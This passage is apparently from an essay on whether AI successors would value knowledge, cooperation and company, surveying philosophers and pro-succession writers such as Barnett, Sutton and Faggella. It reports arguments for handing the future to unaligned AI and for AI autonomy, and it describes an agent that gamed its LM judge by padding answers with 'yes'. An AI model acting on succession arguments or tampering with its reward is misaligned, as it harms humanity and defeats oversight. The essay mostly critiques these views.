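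The philosopher Nick Land welcomes this result. He argues that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating means, so it makes no sense to look for ends anywhere else. Every intelligent agent needs the means Omohundro listed, and the most powerful of these is becoming more intelligent. He concludes that a mind that puts everything into improving its own intelligence will beat one that diverts resources to some other goal, and that in the long run only the first kind will remain. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog post about Land's argument, Pollack contrasts it with the view that the pursuit of resources should be subordinate to some higher end, and asks defenders of that view to explain what the end is and why it should come first.

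Land's first step is a reasonable guess about where final values come from, but the means that get exaggerated into final values can be as varied as a taste for sugar and a love of the sea. Carlsmith's paperclip maximizer illustrates the problem with the last step. A mind with some other goal would also improve its intelligence for as long as doing so helped with that goal. Land's mind would pull ahead only once further improvement was no longer worth it to the other mind, and the lead would matter only if the extra intelligence were enough to overcome an established defender.

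Land has a better argument about whether minds can preserve their goals at all. In one thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't want people to die. Land asks what Gandhi should do about a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't predict without taking it. Gandhi's present values can favor taking it. If he thought the pill would make him ten times better at preventing violence, with a 50% chance that he would stop caring about violence, he would prevent five times as much on average, so he should take it unless the changed Gandhi might do serious harm.

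A mind that accepts many such gambles may eventually lose the values that led it to accept them. If each upgrade has a 5% chance of destroying a value, the value has about a 60% chance of surviving ten upgrades and an 8% chance of surviving fifty. A careful mind could reduce the risk by testing each upgrade on a copy of itself, but a rival that skipped the tests would improve faster.

The future Land envisions would be full of inquiry, because a mind can't improve itself without learning. Carlsmith, who thinks unconstrained competition could be very bad, still sees a similarity between valuing knowledge for its own sake and valuing growth. Curiosity might therefore survive competition better than love of others' company, at least where inquiry is useful. It is unclear whether such a future would contain anyone to benefit from the inquiry.

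### Waiting, winning and making agreements

The music lovers in the example could keep up with their rivals by launching their seeds first and holding their concerts afterwards. A colony that used nearly all its resources on seeds would need about another century to rebuild them, while a star like the Sun has around five billion years left. Waiting 200 years would use up about one part in 25 million of that time. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar advantage for patient people, who save more and so come to control more of the world's wealth. But patience helps people with selfish or misguided aims as much as people with kind ones.

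Colonists who value music can put off concerts while they race to settle new stars. They lose little by waiting, as long as the race ends or moves on and competing doesn't destroy the resources they were saving. If a rival gains even a little speed by burning up each star before leaving it, they have to do the same or fall behind. They also have to keep wanting concerts through thousands of generations without any. Machines could do this more reliably than animals, since they can copy their goals exactly and check the copies. If all the competitors do so, selection has little variation in values to act on.

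A civilization could also end the competition by getting so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the kinds of descendants we have will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A civilization with a secure lead could devote as many resources as it liked to music, but it would have to stop dangerous rivals from arising among its own colonies, which might be many light-years away. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such control, perhaps including limits on space settlement, reproduction and weapons. He also finds this frightening, because the same powers could produce tyranny or permanent stagnation. A secure lead also preserves the leader's values whether they are good or bad.

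Nobody would need to be in charge if territory were much easier to defend than to conquer. One reader of Carlsmith's talk puts the chance of this at about 80%, because distances in space are large and an attacker would have to send far more than the defender needs. They estimate that leaving locusts alone would lose about a fifth of the future's value. But they also note that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets, and that someone might find a way to start a chain reaction that destroys whole regions. Carlsmith and his readers offer only rough guesses about how such wars would go.

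The remaining option is for minds with different values to make enforceable agreements. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that superintelligence could make contracts completely reliable, which would allow very large gains from trade. For example, people with ordinary values might take the Milky Way, while a minority that wanted as many happy lives as possible took every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility of a similar deal between people who want the future to stay recognizably human and people who want successors with radically different values.

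Such deals work well when the parties want different things, but badly when each wants every available galaxy for its own purpose, as the locust does and many other minds might. Reliable contracts might also make threats more believable. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources. Only a mind that cares about others can be threatened in this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would agree to a law against such threats, or that the law would last.

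## What such values are worth if pursued only as means, or held only in part

In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks which human pursuits any goal would produce. Even an agent that wants only paperclips would have to do science, because better physics means better paperclip machines. It might not make art, since people may make art mostly to impress one another, and he thinks music is probably an accident of how human brains work.

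Suppose the maximizer learns more physics in a year than humans have in their whole history, but values that knowledge only as a means of making paperclips. One observer might call this a magnificent achievement, and another might say that nothing worthwhile had happened. They disagree about the fifth step in the optimistic argument, and no discovery about how minds evolve or learn could settle their disagreement.

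### Wanting a thing and its being good

Even if the maximizer's physics is only a means to paperclips, and paperclips are worthless, it doesn't follow that its physics is worthless. Korsgaard (1996) explains why in *Two distinctions in goodness*. She thinks philosophers often confuse two distinctions. The first, between ends and means, is about how someone values a thing. The second, between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, is about whether a thing's goodness comes from the thing itself or from another source.

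Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives examples of people whose attitudes don't match the worth of what they value. A miser loves money for its own sake, though money is good only for its effects. A schemer treats another person as a tool, though that person matters in herself. A thing can be useful even when nobody uses it, as penicillin was for millennia before anyone discovered what it could do.

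So all intelligent beings could value something for its own sake, and it could still be worthless. If competition left a galaxy full of minds that loved growth for its own sake, that wouldn't make growth any better. Likewise, the maximizer's indifference to physics doesn't make the physics it does worthless, just as the schemer's indifference to his victim doesn't make the victim worthless.

Korsgaard thinks that choosing a thing can make it good, if the right sort of person makes the choice. According to Langton, Korsgaard reads Kant as saying that happiness is good because a person of good will chooses it as an end. Langton thinks Kant's main reason was that such a person deserves happiness. If Korsgaard is right, a decent civilization that loved astronomy would add to the worth of astronomy by loving it. A kind person whose hobby was paperclips might likewise add to the worth of paperclips,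 but the paperclip maximizer would not, because an agent that would kill everyone to make them doesn't have a good will.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the same knowledge could be worth more in one mind than in another. *Value Theory* (2014), a survey by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, describes a strict test under which a thing is intrinsically good if a universe containing only that thing would be good. On this view, a piece of knowledge has the same worth whatever its surroundings.

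*A Distinction in Value* (1999) defends the alternative, that a thing can be good as an end because of its relations to other things. Supporters cite one of Princess Diana's dresses and Abraham Lincoln's pen as examples. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, replies that such objects can't be good as ends at all. Someone who accepts the strict test can still prefer the civilization that loves physics, but has to count that love as a separate good.

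### What knowledge is worth

Hedonists think that only experience matters, so knowledge is worth only the pleasure it brings or the suffering it prevents. Objective list theories add other goods, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, which make a life better whether or not they make it more pleasant. The philosopher W. D. Ross asked readers to imagine two worlds with equal virtue and pleasure, but where people in one understood the laws of nature far better. He thought nobody could doubt that this world was better. Perfectionists reach a similar conclusion by arguing that a good life develops the abilities central to one's nature, such as reason.

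Others think it also matters whether anyone loves the knowledge. G. E. Moore argued that a whole can be worth much more or less than the sum of its parts, and called such wholes *organic unities*. A beautiful painting that nobody sees may be worth little, and so may awareness of nothing in particular, but someone's delighted awareness of the painting may be worth a great deal.

Hurka's own theory starts with a list of goods, such as pleasure and knowledge, and adds a rule that loving a good thing for itself is also good. He calls the account *recursive* because the rule applies to its own results. If knowledge is good, so is loving knowledge, and so is being glad that a friend loves it. He also holds that loving something good is always worth less than the thing itself.

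Hedonists, list theorists and Hurka would disagree about two geologists who work out the age of the same rock, one out of fascination and the other only for her salary. A hedonist compares how much each enjoyed the work and what the result does for other people. A list theorist says both have gained the same knowledge, which is equally good for each. Hurka also counts the fascinated geologist's love of that knowledge as good, but less good than the knowledge itself. If the knowledge is worth 10, the love is worth less than 10, so the salaried geologist achieves more than half as much value as her colleague.

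Moore's theory sets no such limit. Knowledge might be worth 1 on its own and 100 in the mind of someone who delights in it, and he did think knowledge had little value by itself. Neither philosopher goes so far as to claim that knowledge is good *only* when someone loves it for itself, though a follower of Moore could come close to that view.

An ant colony is a harder case, because it can settle on the shorter of two paths to food without any ant comparing them. Ants leave scent as they travel, and they make more trips per hour on the shorter path, so the scent there builds up faster and attracts more ants. A hedonist would value this only for what the ants feel, if they feel anything. A list theorist could call it an achievement, but would find no love of knowledge in it and very little knowledge, because nothing in the colony understands why the path is better.

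Unlike the ants, the paperclip maximizer would have general theories, and it could explain why they were true and work out what followed from them. If understanding is good whatever the motive for seeking it, the maximizer would have a great deal of something good.

Whether curiosity pursued only as a means has any worth depends on whether understanding needs a conscious mind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society with technology far beyond ours but no conscious beings, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. It would make discoveries, sign contracts and build elaborate structures, but nobody would be there to benefit.

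A hedonist says that Bostrom's society is worth nothing, and Korsgaard agrees for a different reason. In *The Natural History of the Good*, Korsgaard (2025) argues that everything good must be good *for* someone, and this society apparently contains no one for anything to be good for. In *On Having a Good*, Korsgaard (2014) considers the objection that a world of happy people seems better than a world of miserable ones even if the two worlds contain different people, so that neither is better for anyone in particular. But this objection depends on the happy world having people in it, so it gives no reason to value an empty one.

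Moore at first thought that something could be good even if nobody ever experienced it. He imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one very beautiful and one very ugly, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. He later doubted that anything without feeling could be good in itself. His first view would allow Bostrom's society some worth, but it's hard to see why technology in particular would be worth admiring when it benefits nobody.

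List theorists can also avoid valuing the empty society. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) distinguishes being good as an end from being what we ultimately care about, because something good as an end may be good as part of something larger. A parent can want her daughter to have friends for more than the practical help they give, while ultimately caring about the daughter. If knowledge is good in the same way, as part of someone's life, it has no worth where there are no lives.

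On most of these views, a society of conscious beings that investigated only for profit would still have some worth, while an unconscious one would have little or none. Alexander hopes consciousness comes with any sufficiently capable information processing but worries that it comes with only a few kinds. Nobody knows which is true, and how much the maximizer's physics matters may depend on the answer.

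### Cooperation without regard for the partner

Cooperation always affects others, so much of its worth depends on what it does for them. If two civilizations of feeling beings hate each other and keep a treaty only because each fears the other's weapons, the treaty still saves billions of lives, and it matters as much to the people it saves as one signed out of friendship would. If two unfeeling paperclip maximizers read each other's code and agree to share a galaxy, they end up with more paperclips than a war would have left them, but this benefits no one.

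Calculated cooperation has little value apart from its results. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant thought this was the right thing to do but had no moral worth, because the shopkeeper would have cheated them if cheating had been more profitable. Moore counted affection between people among the greatest goods, and the shopkeeper has none for his customers. Under Hurka's rule, caring about a partner's happiness for its own sake is good, while indifference to a partner's suffering is a vice. A relationship with a partner who would be indifferent to your death once you stopped being useful might therefore be worse than neutral.

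People may achieve something together without caring about one another. The members of an orchestra who play only for their fees, and can't stand each other, may give a superb performance. An objective list theorist can count the performance as an achievement, but it would be just as much of one if a single musician could play all the parts. So the worth is in the music, and the players' cooperation is only a means of producing it.

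Motive matters more for cooperation than for knowledge. An understanding of gravity is the same whether someone acquired it out of curiosity or for money, but people value a friendship partly for the friend's attitude toward them. Someone who discovered that an old friend had only wanted her business contacts would feel that she had lost the friendship, even if she had enjoyed their dinners together.

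Regard for others needn't involve affection. Carlsmith describes being "nice" as giving other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight, even when one doesn't share them. He imagines a group of people who keep the law, treat others kindly and spend all their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their garages and back gardens. Their neighbours have no more reason to interfere with them than with stamp collectors. He thinks it would be right to leave even a whole civilization of paperclip makers mostly alone if it were peaceful and contained no suffering, although its members got little happiness from their work.

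These people share almost none of our tastes, but it would be odd to call them worthless. They keep their promises because other people's wishes matter to them, and they would still do so if they became powerful enough to break promises safely. A civilization of such beings would be a good neighbour even if everything it made was pointless, while one that loved art and science might still treat its neighbours terribly.

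### How much of the future inquiry would fill

If inquiry as a means has some worth, the amount of it also matters. A mind that investigates only as a means to something else stops when the answers no longer help, as the player with two levers stopped testing. Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake eater devotes one galaxy out of a billion to research for a million years. If the galaxies stay usable for ten billion years, that research uses about one ten-trillionth of their combined time.

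The range of inquiry would be narrow too. A paperclip maximizer would want to know about metals, energy and the behaviour of possible rivals, but it would have little reason to ask why Rome fell or what dinosaurs sounded like. Someone who wanted to understand things for their own sake could keep learning indefinitely, because there are always more questions to answer, at least in mathematics.

Some critics of Yudkowsky reply that competition with increasingly clever rivals would keep minds learning, but a lasting agreement or a secure lead would remove the need to learn.

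A list theorist could also say that having knowledge matters, rather than acquiring it, so a civilization that finished physics would keep the benefit forever. But a civilization that valued knowledge only as a means would keep only the knowledge it needed. Alexander's paperclip maximizer erases all records of human history to make paperclips from their atoms.

Still, a tiny share of a vast future can be a large amount. A galaxy devoted to research for a million years would produce far more discoveries than humans have ever made. One of Yudkowsky's readers argues that a paperclip maximizer's life would supply more interesting books than everything yet written on Earth, because it would solve harder problems than we do. That argument assumes someone would be there to find the books interesting.

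### Losing one value, or a little of each

Minds that evolved or trained independently would probably share some human values and lack others. The worth of a future they shaped would depend on how those values combine. Yudkowsky has long argued that value is *fragile*, meaning that losing just one of the several dimensions of human value can make the future worthless. A civilization with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. One with every value except concern for experience might keep making genuine discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a civilization is possible.

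The opposite view is that values add up, so losing one of five equally important values removes a fifth of the total. In the invented table below, each civilization has a score between 0 and 1 for experience, knowledge, regard for others, company and variety. The first method of combining the scores averages them, and the second multiplies them. The third multiplies the experience score by the average of the other four, on the theory that the other goods matter only if someone experiences them.

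| Civilization | Average of all five | Product of all five | Experience × average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on everything | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 on everything | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 1 on everything except variety, which is 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 on everything except experience, which is 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging seems wrong for the last civilization, Bostrom's empty society, and multiplying everything seems wrong for the one without variety. Its members live the same wonderful day over and over, which wastes what they might have done, but each of them is happy and has friends. It's hard to believe that their world is no better than bare rock. The mixed method avoids both results and partly resembles Yudkowsky's own view, since he says that not every single loss would be fatal.

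*In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. It adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had independently evolved just these three. An optimist about convergence can therefore hope for a fairly short list of values. Social evolution might supply sympathy, at least towards partners, and a drive for novelty might supply something like boredom. But if all three are necessary, a mind with only two of them would not secure two-thirds of a good future's value.

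*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses a multiplicative model to show how easily an impressive future could fall short. A future's value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The published figures match a version with five factors, in which the average future is worth about 0.03 and three-quarters are worth less than 0.034. Only one in a thousand is worth about 0.48 or more. A typical factor is still 0.5, so most of these futures do respectably in most ways but lose nearly all their value because several moderate faults multiply together.

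*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model can't represent futures that are worse than nothing, because a product of positive numbers is never negative. Allowing negative scores wouldn't help, since two terrible features would multiply to make something good. This matters when cooperation and inquiry are pursued as means, because an efficient society might run on workers who suffer, or experiment on minds that feel pain. The model also gives extreme results when there are many factors. With 66 of them, the average future would be worth about 10⁻²⁰ times as much as the best.

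Besides using the toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of futures by comparing them with gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as the best achievable one if a coin toss between the best one and extinction would be better than that future. They call a moral view *fussy* if few likely futures reach half, and *easygoing* if many do. Most of the views they examine turn out to be fussy, even though a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion free and happy people in our solar system sounds like a success.

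If value grows in proportion to the resources used, a civilization must use most of the resources within reach to achieve most of the possible value. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so a perfect civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Filling every galaxy might not be enough either, because the best use of a star may be many times better than an ordinary good one. A civilization of people who enjoyed research and company might be using its stars very inefficiently by a hedonist's standards.

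If value has an upper limit, a small utopia might come close to it. But suppose that bad things have a limit too, and that good and bad count separately. If one happy solar system gets halfway to the upper limit, one miserable solar system might get halfway to the lower one. A single miserable solar system would then halve the value of a civilization that had otherwise filled the universe with happy lives.

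A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is more forgiving, but it has its own strange consequence. A million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery would cancel out, and adding one happy solar system would raise the total from zero to most of what was achievable. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong.

This counts against the hope that convergence alone will produce a nearly ideal future, but a small fraction of the best future isn't necessarily bleak. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our world, even with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. An outcome worth a millionth of the best could still contain billions of people who were glad to be alive. Whether it counts as good depends on whether one compares it with the best possible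 future or with an empty universe.

### Successors nobody designed to be good

In 2018, Christiano asked which AIs would be worth handing the universe to even if they didn't share our aims. He called an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that did what people wanted. If extinction is worth 0 and the AI that does what people want is worth 1, a good successor is worth more than 0.9. He also guessed that if people failed to build the AI they wanted, the flourishing of AIs with other aims would recover about a quarter of the lost expected value, though he said further thought could lower this to nothing or raise it above 90%.

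He warned against confusing whether an AI deserves moral concern with whether it wants good things. It would be wrong to torture a conscious AI that cared only about paperclips, but that is no reason to let it decide what happens to the stars. He also thought that people who expect AI to be like their children could just as well compare it to a corporation such as PepsiCo. Corporations pursue inquiry and cooperation as means, running laboratories and honouring contracts for profit. Much of the good that happens inside them comes from employees who like their work and one another. An automated corporation might still run laboratories and honour contracts without any such employees.

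Christiano thought some successors would be good. As an example, he described simulating the evolution of life until a civilization appeared, then letting its members take over from us, though he admitted this was insane as a practical plan. He doubted that small differences in their history, such as planets 10% smaller than ours, would much affect their moral worth. Before handing over control, he would also test whether they were willing to do the same for others. His candidates would thus have histories much like ours and a record of decency, so his example is little help in judging the worth of a mind that came from a different process.

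Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, goes much further in defending unaligned AI. He argues that total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, have no clear reason to prefer AIs that share human preferences. Even a civilization of paperclip makers could be conscious and get satisfaction from its work. He considers a person's desire for a luxury watch no nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and either could be pleased to get what they wanted.

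He thinks such AIs would probably be conscious, since consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, and many theories explain it in terms of kinds of information processing that machines could also do. He also points out that humans aren't trying to maximize wellbeing. Most people want to preserve wild habitats rather than fill them with happy minds, and they spend their money mainly on themselves and their families. So humans in charge of obedient AI might not create many more happy beings than AI would create on its own.

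Part of his case is that he expects unaligned AIs to pick up preferences somewhat like ours from human writing. His comparison with human behaviour is stronger, because it applies to any successor. If the alternative to a strange civilization is a selfish one, the strange one can more easily match its value.

But wellbeing as a by-product is likely to be scarce. In a discussion of his essay, Christiano argued that if you weren't happy for an AI to get what it wanted, it probably wouldn't produce much of value by luck, because nobody would be trying to produce it. Suppose a paperclip civilization spends 1% of its resources on conscious workers who enjoy their jobs, and the rest on paperclips. A civilization that cared about its members might spend half its resources on them, and so support 50 times as many at the same standard. If the paperclip makers found a way to do the work without conscious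 workers, they would have no reason to keep spending anything on them.

Final values matter most once companions stop being useful, even to someone who cares only about experience. Minds that wanted company for its own sake would still have a reason to make more companions, while minds that were merely conscious would not, however much they enjoyed themselves. Barnett's argument therefore works best for successors that value one another, whether or not they share any of our other values.

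Even if AIs have these values, judging them by their values alone leaves out how they came to power. Barnett agrees that people alive today have a strong reason to want AI that shares their preferences, because it would be likely to keep them alive. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and are presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own, but he still thinks we should stop them if we can. What they might do with the galaxy afterwards doesn't give them a right to our lives, and he suggests that if they want to kill us, they aren't as superior as they think.

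## Claims that AI will carry on the human project of discovery

Barnett defends unaligned AI mainly on the grounds that it might get satisfaction from its work. Other writers welcome AI successors because they expect AI to continue humanity's search for knowledge. Few of these writers set out their reasoning step by step, so it takes some work to tell which of the five links in the optimistic argument they defend and which they assume.

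In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known image by describing intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes his explanation that the prospect didn't alarm him because the machines would be "built in our image and likeness, ourselves in more potent form". Machines that resembled us that closely would presumably inherit our curiosity and sociability. But Moravec also argued that we should be indifferent to the change, because competition will push human and machine minds towards the same efficient form anyway. If so, competition could also change the traits the machines inherited from us, and those traits may not last much longer than we do.

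The historian of science Steven Dick's "Intelligence Principle" (2003) holds that maintaining, improving and passing on knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution, and that intelligence will be improved wherever it can be. He concludes that civilizations much older than ours have probably replaced their biological brains with artificial ones. The principle describes what civilizations do but not why, so a paperclip maximizer could follow it too.

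In *Novacene* (2019), the scientist James Lovelock predicted that electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, would take over from humans the work of understanding the universe. He thought they would not destroy life on Earth, because they too would need a cool planet and living things help keep it cool. This reason to protect forests and oceans would last only until the cyborgs had a better way to cool the planet.

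Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress makes learning part of a machine's goal, which gives him a mechanism the others lack, by which inquiry could become a final value. But an engineer puts that goal there, so the mechanism isn't evidence that minds converge on curiosity. He expects curious AIs to spread through space, where most of the resources are, and to find life on Earth fascinating as long as they don't fully understand it. His theory implies that they would get no more reward from watching it after that.

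Elon Musk expressed a similar hope when he launched his own AI company in 2023. He said that the safest AI would be a maximally curious one, because it would find a universe with humans in it more interesting than one without. He had earlier quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who went further. At Musk's birthday party in 2015, according to a report that Astral Codex Ten cites, Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page describing digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

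Musk's argument works only if an AI that is interested in humans would treat them as if it cared about them. Biologists find mice very interesting but still dissect them. A curious AI might also learn more from a million new species than from humans, or it might keep a few thousand humans and use the rest of the planet for something else.

### Sutton and the age of design

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued for succession repeatedly since 2023, when he gave a keynote called "AI Succession". That summer he also argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?* In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

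1. No government or organization controls the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten gives some reasons to doubt that augmented humans are a lasting possibility. People have never merged with tools such as swords or cars, even where surgery would allow it. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but today the human adds nothing.

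Sutton's four steps are about who will have power, so someone could accept all of them and still expect AI to fill the galaxy with paperclips. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, but NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him calling the arrival of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good".

Sutton's reasons for welcoming such AI draw on the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding what they copy, so parents can produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. Sutton thinks we are now entering an "age of design", in which people understand the minds they build and can change them, and those minds will design others. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports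 his view that making such machines is part of humans' role in the universe. He thinks we can choose whether to see them as our offspring and feel proud, or as strangers and feel horrified.

Patel replied that kinship isn't enough. Nazis were human, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. The age of design also weakens the reasons for expecting decent values to arise on their own. Natural selection made company and discovery rewarding to animals that couldn't understand their benefits. A designed mind would have whatever values its designers gave it or failed to notice, and after a few rounds of design, the designers would be machines too. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values as parents do with their children, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. He said that change should be voluntary, but nothing in his four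 steps makes that likely.

In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again called AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development, and said that the AI of the future will learn from experience instead of human data. By June, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he was arguing that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can imitate but can't evaluate its own outputs. His new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, its founders reason that the world is so much more complex than any agent that agents have to keep updating their picture of it.

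If that is right, there may always be something useful left to learn, which supports the claim that inquiry will last. But a mind could keep inquiring without valuing inquiry for its own sake, and one with a simple goal could still decide that it knew enough. The best reason to expect AIs to resemble us is that they learned from our writing, and that reason wouldn't apply to AIs that learned from experience instead. The successors Sutton describes would therefore be better evidence about convergence than today's language models, but he gives no reason to think they would value what we value.

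### Worthy successors

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. About 100 guests came to a symposium he held on the idea in San Francisco. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes one such event, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should instead be a tool for human flourishing. According to Futurism, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that the few people who want AI to take precedence over humans hold positions of great influence.

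A worthy successor is by definition worth having, so the difficulty is in building and recognizing one. Faggella, quoted by Kulveit, describes such a successor as above man "as man is above rodents". Rats cannot judge whether humans deserve the Earth, and they have benefited little from human superiority. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that building a worthy successor would make sense if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but denies that a successor's superiority would be a reason to choose it over our own descendants.

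The table shows which links in the optimistic argument each of these writers defends. The numbers stand for common behaviour (1), final value (2), wide scope (3), lasting values (4) and a worthwhile future (5).

| Writer | Argues for | Takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Machines will inherit our values (2) | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Dick | Inquiry is common and lasts (1 and 4) | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Lovelock | Successors will seek understanding and spare other life while they need it (1 and part of 3) | 2, 4 and 5 |
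| Schmidhuber | Machines can want to learn for its own sake (2), and life will interest them for a time (part of 3) | 4 and 5 |
| Musk | A curious AI would keep humans (3) | 2, 4 and 5 |
| Sutton | None directly, only that AI will gain power | All five |
| Faggella | What would make a successor worth having (5) | That someone can secure the other four |

### Pressman's estimate

John David Pressman, who writes about AI and trains language-model agents, is more explicit than any of them. He starts from Yudkowsky's standard, given in an interview with Faggella, that a valuable future would contain "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". The standard doesn't mention humans, and it covers knowledge only as a possible kind of fun. Pressman accepts it but disagrees with Yudkowsky about how likely AI successors are to meet it. He estimates the chance that they would have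 each of six properties, using Yudkowsky's older writing for the details of fun.

| Property | Chance | Pressman's reason |
|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | 0.8 | Language models seem aware of themselves and tend to say that there is something it is like to be them. |
| There are others to care about | 0.9 | Hardly anyone expects to run one big AI, and the distances between stars would split even a single mind into several. |
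| They care about one another | 0.99 | Minds that want to have fun will want to have it together. |
| They get bored | 0.9 | Models that predict text easily get stuck repeating themselves, so working agents need something to break the loop. |
| They avoid *wireheading*, which means tampering with their own reward instead of earning it | 0.8 | The problem appears early and makes agents useless, so developers must solve it before they can build general ones. |
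| They keep choosing what to learn next | 0.9 | Successful agents already do this, including humans and AI systems that play Minecraft. |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 0.46, which he calls a coin flip. He lowers this to about a third because the list leaves things out, which is equivalent to adding two more properties with an 85% chance each. He also gives a 50% chance that successors would feel they had a will of their own. Including this would have halved the result, but he leaves it out because he thinks a good future doesn't need it.

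Alexander is less confident about the first two properties. He points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. He would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly distinct individuals, and he isn't sure that many copies of one model would be more like a nation than a hive mind. Pressman himself thinks an AI is less likely to be conscious the more it relies on searching through possible plans rather than on a network like a language model's.

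The highest figure, for caring, has the weakest support. Pressman observes that people spend hours on video games without expecting money, mates or status, so games show what humans enjoy for its own sake. He argues that if AIs also wanted fun, they would cooperate to get it, and would have to make the games worth joining for other players. He admits that this isn't quite kindness. The AIs would also be valuing company as a means to fun, so they would stop seeking it once they had more fun alone or with a program they had written to be the perfect opponent.

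He thinks that for most of history people wanted children largely because children were useful, and that birth rates have fallen for 200 years because children became an economic burden. If so, what looked like a basic human desire faded when its benefits did. A society of AIs that socialised only for the benefits could stop doing so in the same way, and probably faster.

The argument about boredom has a similar gap. A mechanism that breaks loops would stop an agent from repeating itself by accident, but it might not stop Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake eater, which repeats itself on purpose after careful research. Pressman's figure isn't higher because he allows for some versions of boredom that we wouldn't value.

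Pressman has seen wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own reward, in one of his agents. It learned to fill its answers with "yes" because this made the language model judging them more likely to say yes too. The habit began as an occasional tic, and he found that correcting such tics early can stop a deliberate strategy from developing. But a good enough planner will still see that tampering with its reward is the easiest way to get it. Pressman compares such a planner to people who could get heroin but don't, because they have learned to fear what it would do to them. He hopes that agents trained first on tasks with checkable results would learn a similar aversion. In the worst case, he says, the problem would stay hidden until the AI was superintelligent.

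Several of these figures rest on Pressman's belief that AI minds won't be very alien. Large models trained on different data learn such similar ways of representing the world that researchers can translate between them. Pressman grants that models with the same picture of the world can still have very different goals. A reader added that goals and characters may vary even when one project is repeated, quoting someone at OpenAI who said that repeating a training run with a new random seed produces a slightly different personality.

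### What the product measures

Several readers objected to the arithmetic. Multiplying the six chances is correct only if the properties are independent, or if each chance is estimated assuming the earlier properties hold, and Pressman doesn't claim either. Otherwise, the chance of having all six could be as high as 0.8, the chance of the least likely property, or as low as 0.29, if no two failures ever occurred together (the chances of failing add up to 0.71). His final estimate of a third is near the bottom of this range.

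The assumption that the properties are independent matters much more for Pressman's estimate of the opposite outcome, a future with nothing of value in it. He multiplies the chances that each of the six properties is missing and gets about one in 2.5 million. But a single flaw in training could remove several properties at once, and his figures are consistent with a chance as high as 1% that all six are missing. Pressman thinks his result is a little extreme, and says he had previously put the chance of this outcome below 1%.

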